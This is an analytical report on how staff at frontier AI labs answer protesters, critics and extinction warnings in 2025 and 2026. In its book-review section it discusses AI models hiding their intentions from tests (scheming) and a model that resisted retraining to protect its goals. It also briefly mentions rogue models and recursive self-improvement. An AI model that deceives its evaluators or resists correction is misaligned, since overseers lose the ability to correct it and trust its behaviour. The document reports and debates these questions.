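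A conditional promise to pause has a low expected cost for the first company to make it. If a pause would cost one of five labs $10 billion, and that lab sees a 1% chance that the other four will agree, the expected cost of promising is $100 million. If the other four have already promised, the fifth lab's promise would trigger the pause and cost it the full $10 billion. Early agreement from Hassabis or Anthropic is therefore weaker evidence of willingness to stop than agreement from the last company would be.

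The verification condition also lets companies delay a pause. They have a good reason to insist on it, because a rival could otherwise keep training in secret. But until someone builds a way to check, a company can sincerely support a conditional pause without having to carry it out.

### Dissent inside Google

Some employees have protested inside their companies, mostly about military and immigration contracts. Fortune (2026) reported in May that more than 600 people at Google had signed an open letter against its deal with the Pentagon, and that DeepMind workers had held a union vote as part of an effort to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using Google's AI.

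In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), Alexander Turner, a former research scientist at DeepMind, describes his months-long campaign to persuade Google to stop serving the immigration authorities. He began it after federal agents killed two people in January, and soon expanded it to oppose an unrestricted military deal. He considered petitions, sit-ins, strikes and mass resignations, but judged them all ineffective. Google had already ignored a large petition on the subject, and he thought it wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. He hoped instead to win over a few people the company couldn't easily replace, such as its chief scientist, Jeff Dean.

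Turner's colleagues were sympathetic when supporting him was easy. More than 125 of them reacted with a heart to an internal message urging Google to stand with Anthropic against the Pentagon. He believed the company disliked open organising in large channels, so he noted who had reacted and contacted them privately. Within a day or two, about 250 people had signed a petition to Dean. Turner also sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight, which Hassabis passed to senior policy staff. Google signed the deal anyway, and Turner left.

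Turner's campaign wasn't about extinction, but it is useful for judging protest at the labs. He had the support of 250 colleagues and direct access to the chief executive, and still couldn't change a contract. The failure of a few dozen outside protesters to stop AI development is therefore weak evidence about their tactics. Turner's experience also suggests that many employees will support a cause quietly, in ways that someone watching from outside the office wouldn't see.

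### Threats and violence

A small number of people have threatened or attacked the companies. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, was threatening to go to several of the company's San Francisco offices and "murder people". *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Kirchner had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He was still missing in April 2026.

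On 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco between three and four in the morning. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within two days police also arrested two people over a shooting at Altman's house, then released them pending investigation. According to Transformer, the two reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

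Pause AI, an international group that campaigns for a halt to dangerous frontier AI development, said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". The group said Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over two years, none of which explicitly called for violence. Stop AI also condemned the attack. It said he once asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting there after moderators told him it would. Both groups said he had never been a member.

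Pause AI and Stop AI differ over breaking the law. Holly Elmore, who runs Pause AI's separate US organisation, said she had expelled Kirchner and Reichstadter because they wanted to use illegal civil disobedience. Stop AI said it had removed both men in 2025. Reichstadter's lawbreaking has been nonviolent, and nothing connects him to Kirchner's threats. He went to jail in December 2025 for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

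Employees inside a building can't always make these distinctions. Someone who had to shelter at work because of a protest group's co-founder has good reason to avoid other protesters. But fear of violence can't fully explain why staff avoid them. Waite saw people at DeepMind looking at the floor in September 2025, two months before the alert at OpenAI, and Platformer's reporter saw people avoiding eye contact a month before the attack on Altman's home.

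The effects of the attacks on office security are also hard to isolate. Anthropic's headquarters was already tightly guarded when Gideon Lewis-Kraus first visited, before any of the attacks. Police were prominent at later protests, but this wasn't clearly a response to the attacks. Organisers had promised a police escort for the July march, and the police line in November followed arrests for blocking the doors. The attacks very likely made staff more nervous, but no public evidence shows how much, or whether they changed anyone's view of the risks from AI.

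Commentators disagree about whether talk of extinction helped cause the attack. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise anxious young people even without a call to violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing campaigners for regulation with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thought ignoring the campaigners' concerns could itself feed resentment.

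If Weiss-Blatt is right, lab employees also contribute to the danger, because they and their bosses have given some of the most quoted warnings of extinction. But if staff spoke less about the risk for that reason, the public would know less about what they believe. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, drew the opposite lesson and said nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

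### Whether protest sways staff

Some people who share the strikers' fears think hunger strikes are a poor tactic. A hunger strike makes its target choose between giving in and looking cruel. This works best when the target could realistically grant the demand and the public is paying attention. A few outsiders can't expect to close a company this way, and they may lose potential allies inside it, since employees who feel treated as villains have less reason to listen.

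Trazzi replied that he hadn't treated Hassabis as a villain, and that his demand was consistent with what Hassabis had already said about safety. He accepted that the criticism applied better to Reichstadter's strike. Supporters of the strikes also point out that any protest against a company implies that it is doing something wrong, and there is no very gentle way to say that its work could kill everyone.

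The observations from London don't settle this argument. Staff who looked at the floor may have felt insulted, ashamed or frightened, or they may just have been in a hurry. The researchers who stopped to talk may already have been worried about AI. To find out whether a strike alienates people, someone would have to ask the same employees for their views before and after one.

To make a broader case for protest, the July appeal cites Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's finding that nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 were about twice as likely to succeed as violent ones. But their study compares large campaigns, mostly against governments and occupying powers, so it can't show whether a picket persuades an engineer. It is stronger evidence against firebombing than for any particular peaceful tactic. The appeal also cites work edited by Marco Giugni on how hard it is to show that a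 movement caused the changes people credit it with.

Employees who have explained why they left cite influences other than protest. Turner left over a contract. Jacob Coxon was working at Anthropic when the July march came to its offices and resigned two months later, but he attributed his decision to that summer's incidents and the speed of progress.

At least eight people left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind after the 2025 hunger strikes and publicly gave reasons other than protests: Sharma, Hitzig, Kalinowski, Turner, Zarkesh, Benton, Coxon and Robinson. This is only weak evidence that protests don't matter. If protests had played a decisive part in one in ten such departures, there would still be a 43% chance of finding none among eight. People may also not mention a protest that influenced them, because they noticed its effect less than that of a dramatic incident or because crediting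 a protester sounds less considered than criticising company strategy.

The protesters may also be wrong to judge themselves by how many staff they convert. Transformer argues that customers, workers, investors and voters have the most leverage over AI companies, and quotes the organiser Alex McCoy as saying that conversations about extinction among rich technology workers won't bring hundreds of people to a protest. On that view, jobs, surveillance and children's safety are better subjects for a march. But a researcher who fears extinction has less reason to join a march about those subjects, so the protests that put the most pressure on a lab may not be the ones its employees find most persuasive.

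## How staff answer criticism in print, online and in politics

Lab employees have answered written criticism much more fully than they have answered protesters. A few have reviewed a book that accuses their industry of risking everyone's life, and others have posted short replies on social media. The employees who chose to speak are a tiny part of the workforce. Posts that criticise their own employer are better evidence of conviction than posts that agree with a colleague or attack a competitor, because they are riskier to write.

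### Whether warnings of extinction are marketing

Axios reported that when Evan Hubinger posted in support of Jacob Coxon in September 2026, many people saw his post as either a public-relations disaster or "fear marketing". Anthropic was then weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion.

Michael Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings about AI can be sincere and still be part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". Companies that hope to be among the most valuable in history have to persuade people that their technology is extraordinarily powerful, and nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. This is the best version of the charge that the warnings are marketing, because it doesn't accuse anyone of lying.

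Drake Thomas of Anthropic denied on 9 September that he and his colleagues were engaged in "galaxy brained marketing", meaning a scheme too clever to be plausible. He and Coxon pointed to money they had given up or would give up. That sacrifice is a good answer to someone who thinks they are pretending to be afraid, but Serazio could accept that they are terrified and still make his argument.

The fullest rebuttal came from an outsider, the blogger Scott Alexander, who has long taken existential risk seriously. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he considers three motives that critics attribute to the companies: to make their products sound impressive, to distract people from present harms, and to obtain rules that only a few big companies could satisfy. He calls all three stories "clearly false".

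Alexander first points out that experts outside the companies are worried too, citing the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey. More than half of its 1,580 respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, about the same share as in 2023 or slightly more. The survey shows that people can reach this view without having company shares to sell, though it can't show that company staff are sincere. Alexander goes too far when he says that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, since Hinton worked at Google until 2023.

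Alexander's second argument is that Dario Amodei's fears about AI are too old to have been invented to sell Anthropic shares in 2026. In October 2013, before he worked in technology, Amodei took part in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told 80,000 Hours that he feared an arms race and hoped AI organisations would cooperate. However, an honest belief can still become commercially useful later.

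Serazio's own research provides some evidence that the warnings don't help the companies. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, so companies' paid advertising seems to promise help with work rather than warn of catastrophe. Mark Zuckerberg, who also sells AI, complained about his rivals' talk of doom instead of copying it. However, Anthropic kept pursuing its share sale after Hubinger's post, so it evidently didn't think the warning had scared off investors. The warning may have attracted some of them, but nobody has shown that.

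The idea that companies want regulation to keep out competitors can be checked against what they ask governments for. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* (2026) reports that in June OpenAI proposed mandatory federal evaluation of the most capable models, but said the evaluators should not be able to "approve or block deployments". A company that wanted the government to shut out its rivals would probably want evaluators to have that power. But OpenAI might still prefer rules it helped write, and Sam Altman asked Congress for a licensing system in 2023.

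### Replies to "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky and Soares accuse companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic of building software without understanding it, in a way closer to alchemy than science.

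Much of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depends on the difference between testing an AI system before it could kill everyone and relying on it afterwards. Developers can observe and correct failures during testing, but afterwards the system must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. In his review of the book, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler compares the problem to a Mars landing, where engineers can only approximate the conditions a spacecraft will meet until it enters the planet's atmosphere.

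Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied within weeks in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (Barak, 2025). He praised Yudkowsky and Soares for being honest about their fears and the policies they want, and agreed that good intentions and market incentives won't make AI safe by themselves. But he thought they saw the world in "binary" terms, whereas he sees AI as improving continuously.

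Barak expects different abilities to pass the human level at different times, with no single moment when a harmless assistant becomes a superintelligence. He also expects people to have better tools for defending themselves and studying the models as models become more capable. If alignment methods are failing, he expects increasingly large accidents well before one that kills everybody. He wrote that humanity will have many shots at getting safety right, but is "still perfectly capable of blowing all its shots".

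Commenters replied that experience with weaker systems may not carry over to a system that can take power. One, who appears to have worked with Barak on a paper about scheming (models covertly pursuing their own goals), thought that as models get better at recognising tests, developers could see the rate of bad behaviour fall to zero and mistake this for progress. Barak answered that for this to happen, models would have to hide their intentions perfectly while they were still imperfect at everything else. He also thought it unlikely that one model would hide its intentions and wait for a later generation to act on its behalf.

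The disagreement therefore depends mainly on whether dangerous systems will make visible mistakes before they are capable enough to win. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July 2026 fits Barak's prediction that they will, and the company tightened its precautions afterwards. But one visible failure doesn't show that more capable systems will also fail visibly.

Barak thought that recursive self-improvement was the only potentially convincing route to a sudden jump. In his example, each model can train a more intelligent successor with a fraction *c* of the computing power that its own training needed, and training time falls in proportion. If the first model takes eight months to train and *c* is one half, its successors take four months, two months, one month and so on, for a total of 8/(1 − *c*), or 16 months. If *c* is 0.9, the total is 80 months.

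Barak argued that even the fast case would take months rather than "split seconds". That is some comfort, although eight months after the first model is very little time for governments to agree on anything. He also wrote that AI didn't seem to be heading towards the fast case at the time, partly because big gains in efficiency would need new chips and data centres. A year later, Anthropic disclosed that its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against self-improvement. This makes Barak's reassurance about the near future less convincing, though it doesn't mean that his *c* has fallen below one.

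Nina Panickssery, a researcher who has worked at Anthropic, objected more to the authors' confidence. In Panickssery (2025), *Book Review*, she shares their general concern but argues that they repeatedly show that something is possible and then treat it as nearly certain. For example, they note that people correctly predicted flight and Moon rockets because the laws of physics allowed them. She calls this "the mother of all selection effects", because it counts only the possible inventions that somebody eventually made.

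Panickssery also doubts that training will produce an AI system with a single alien goal. People choose the training data, and most training tasks involve following a person's instructions. If a model did develop one overriding goal, she thinks it would more likely resemble following instructions. The authors cite as evidence models that reasoned about how to avoid retraining. She replies that in the Anthropic experiment, researchers first trained the model to be harmless and then showed that it resisted training to be harmful, so it was defending a goal that people had given it.

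This is a fair reply to the claim about alien goals. It is less reassuring about whether a model can be corrected, since one that can protect a good goal from retraining might also protect a bad one. But the model would first have to acquire a bad goal, and Panickssery thinks the authors haven't shown that to be likely.

Panickssery criticised Scott Alexander's review of the book before she had read the book itself. When *A review of Nina Panickssery’s review* criticised her post, she conceded in a reply that the post had been "somewhat sloppy". She restated her view that the risk is neither fake nor trivially low, but far lower than Yudkowsky and Soares claim.

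Neither reviewer accepted the authors' call to stop AI development. Panickssery wrote that continuing could be sensible if progress is gradual, because better models can help with safety research. Barak said his view implied very different policies from a near-total ban. Their conclusions suit the industry they work in, but they gave reasons that outsiders can check, and several argued with them in detail.

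Some staff conceded more in 2026. Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet, and Anna Wang, who had moved there from Google DeepMind, wrote on 9 September that there was "not yet a viable scientific plan" for the risks from recursively self-improving AI. That is close to the book's complaint that companies are building something they don't know how to control. These are different people from the staff who reviewed the book, so their statements don't show that staff opinion had shifted since 2025.

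### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Another common criticism is that newspapers and politicians who worry about extinction give less attention to job losses, surveillance and data centres. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall (2026) reports a related argument from security experts, who say the incidents already on record warrant tighter oversight rather than panic.

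Some lab employees see reasons to worry about AI besides extinction. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote on 9 September 2026 that he didn't know his probability of "literal extinction", but saw several ways in which AI could go badly for humanity. Barak had written a year earlier that AI could cause catastrophes without killing everyone. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that people "dont have to believe in existential risk or job loss" to find AI frightening. He thought that machines able to reproduce human thought could be traumatic even if they always obeyed, because they change what it means to be human.

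Alexander Turner's conduct is better evidence than any of these remarks. After Coxon's resignation, he wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. His job at Google DeepMind was to work on preventing that, but he spent his last months there campaigning against Google's government contracts. His fear of extinction evidently didn't stop him from caring about how governments were already using AI.

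A single employee can't settle whether extinction risk and AI's other problems compete for public attention. However, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* noted that until September 2026 much of the backlash against AI was about jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. The labs' leaders had been warning of extinction for years by then, and their warnings evidently hadn't kept people from noticing these other problems.

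The companies answer complaints about data centres mostly with promises to local communities. When OpenAI began building one in Michigan in 2026, it promised to protect residents from higher electricity prices, create union construction jobs and pay to refurbish a local recreation centre, according to Transformer. These promises address local concerns, but not the objection that the data centre will help train a dangerous model.

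### The public alarm of September 2026

Two days after Coxon resigned, Axios reported that the labs were "in full panic" about public opinion. They feared that people disliked AI and hated data centres, and they didn't know how to advertise AI's benefits while the news was full of stories about rogue models. Their worst fear was that both political parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the November elections.

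Axios also explained why the companies had trouble convincing the public. Most people used AI as a better search engine or to write emails, and found it only modestly useful. Lab staff spent all day with rapidly improving models, some of which the public wouldn't see for weeks. When the companies said AI was about to become vastly more powerful, people asked why they were racing to build it. Warnings of catastrophe from companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars made critics suspect hypocrisy or marketing.

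The employees who posted that week mostly agreed that there was cause for alarm. Wang, who said she was writing in a personal capacity, described Coxon's view as "a common sentiment amongst my peers" and urged readers to "look up". Wolfe called the pace of development "frankly terrifying" and thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes.

These admissions drew criticism. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which collected nine warnings from current and former staff and others in the field, asked why they hadn't spoken up sooner. It reminded Hubinger that making a plan for alignment was his job, and asked whether Wang bore any personal responsibility and whether Thomas would really burn his shares once Anthropic went public.

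The first complaint is partly unfair, since the heads of the labs had warned of extinction in 2023 and more than a thousand employees had asked for ways to slow AI down only six weeks before. The complaint about responsibility is harder to answer, because an employee who tells the public that the work is dangerous still has to explain why they are doing it, and a short post rarely includes that explanation.

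Roon had anticipated some of this hostility in early June, three months before Coxon's posts. He wrote that the frontier labs don't have "comms problems", and that "reality right now has a comms problem". He thought that what was happening was a little scary and that no kind words would make people feel much better, especially not words from those profiting from it.

He has a point, because better slogans wouldn't change what the models can do or what their builders believe. But the companies help create the reality he describes. They decide how fast to release models and what safeguards to use, so they can give people fewer reasons to be afraid as well as explain themselves better.

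Politicians responded more quickly to the warnings than they had to the carefully worded July statement. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Even Ted Cruz, a Republican who wanted to beat China, said AI needed guardrails. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction and worried instead about losing to China (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). A senior Pentagon official also rejected the warnings (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*).

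### Dissent over OpenAI's treatment of its critics

The clearest case of an employee siding with outside critics against his own company began in August 2025, when a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to Nathan Calvin. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, a policy nonprofit with three full-time employees that was working on SB 53, California's AI safety law. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) gives the main account of the dispute.

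OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its plan to restructure, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. OpenAI subpoenaed Calvin's private communications about SB 53. It also subpoenaed Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog group called the Midas Project. Johnston said that in practice OpenAI was requesting a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had talked to about the restructuring.

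Calvin waited until the governor had signed SB 53 before giving his full account on 10 October. He accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He said Encode had no funding from Musk and had refused to hand over any documents, and that OpenAI hadn't replied.

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded the same day in a personal capacity. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great", that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career", and that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but thought the company could fight him with public information and engage productively on SB 53.

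Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a standard way to gather information in a lawsuit. He said Encode's support for Musk and incomplete disclosure of its funding raised fair questions about whether it was working with OpenAI's competitors. Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI #15*, replied that subpoenas may be routine, but that it was not routine to demand so much from a group because it filed a supporting brief. Investigating Musk's funding would require only information about his dealings with Encode, so Kwon's explanation doesn't account very well for the request about SB 53.

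In a post reprinted in *OpenAI #15*, Steven Adler suspected that "almost nobody who works at OpenAI" knew about any of this. Calvin himself distinguished the company's tactics from its staff, many of whom he thought cared a lot about doing good. The subpoenas are therefore evidence about OpenAI's lawyers and executives, but only weak evidence of how its researchers regard critics.

Achiam kept his job. OpenAI closed his team four months later and made him chief futurist, but no public evidence connects the change to his post. By June 2026 he was defending the company again, claiming that the public already owned about 26% of it through the OpenAI Foundation. His case shows that a senior employee could criticise OpenAI's conduct and stay, but it doesn't show how the company would treat a junior one, especially after it fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026.

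OpenAI later endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, which Encode had helped to organise, so relations between the two seem to have improved.

OpenAI's political connections caused further embarrassment in June 2026. Greg Brockman, its president, had donated to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes much AI regulation. The group turned out to be behind fake Twitter accounts, including one that posed as an anti-AI activist and posted violent rhetoric. Its nonprofit arm called them parody accounts run by an outside vendor. Earlier that week, Transformer reports, OpenAI had said that it didn't direct the group and that advocates shouldn't use "tactics like astroturfing" (faking grassroots support). Altman said he would like money out of politics, but defended Brockman's donations as a way to "fight back" against competitors.

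### Criticism between labs

Staff also criticise other companies, often more bluntly than their own. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the developer's report on a model's safety tests and known dangers. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that Samuel Marks of Anthropic called this "reckless". Marks wanted to know which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards.

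Barak, at OpenAI, made the same complaint. According to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, he pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and even the Chinese company DeepSeek usually publish such reports. Barak, who also writes about superintelligence, objected to Grok's "companion mode" as well, which he said was an attempt to amplify the worst existing problems with emotional dependence on chatbots.

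Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety and directs the Center for AI Safety, rejected the claim that the company had done no testing. He said it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he didn't give the results. He addressed the suspicion that xAI had been careless, but not the complaint that nobody outside the company could check its testing.

Marks and Barak worked for xAI's competitors, and Musk was suing Barak's employer, so they risked little by criticizing xAI. Their criticism was also better supported than it would have been against some other labs. Google and OpenAI had both released models that year before publishing the accompanying safety reports, but they did publish them later. xAI had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its risk assessments, and anyone could see that its report was missing. The criticism was therefore sound, even if Marks and Barak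 had an interest in xAI looking bad.
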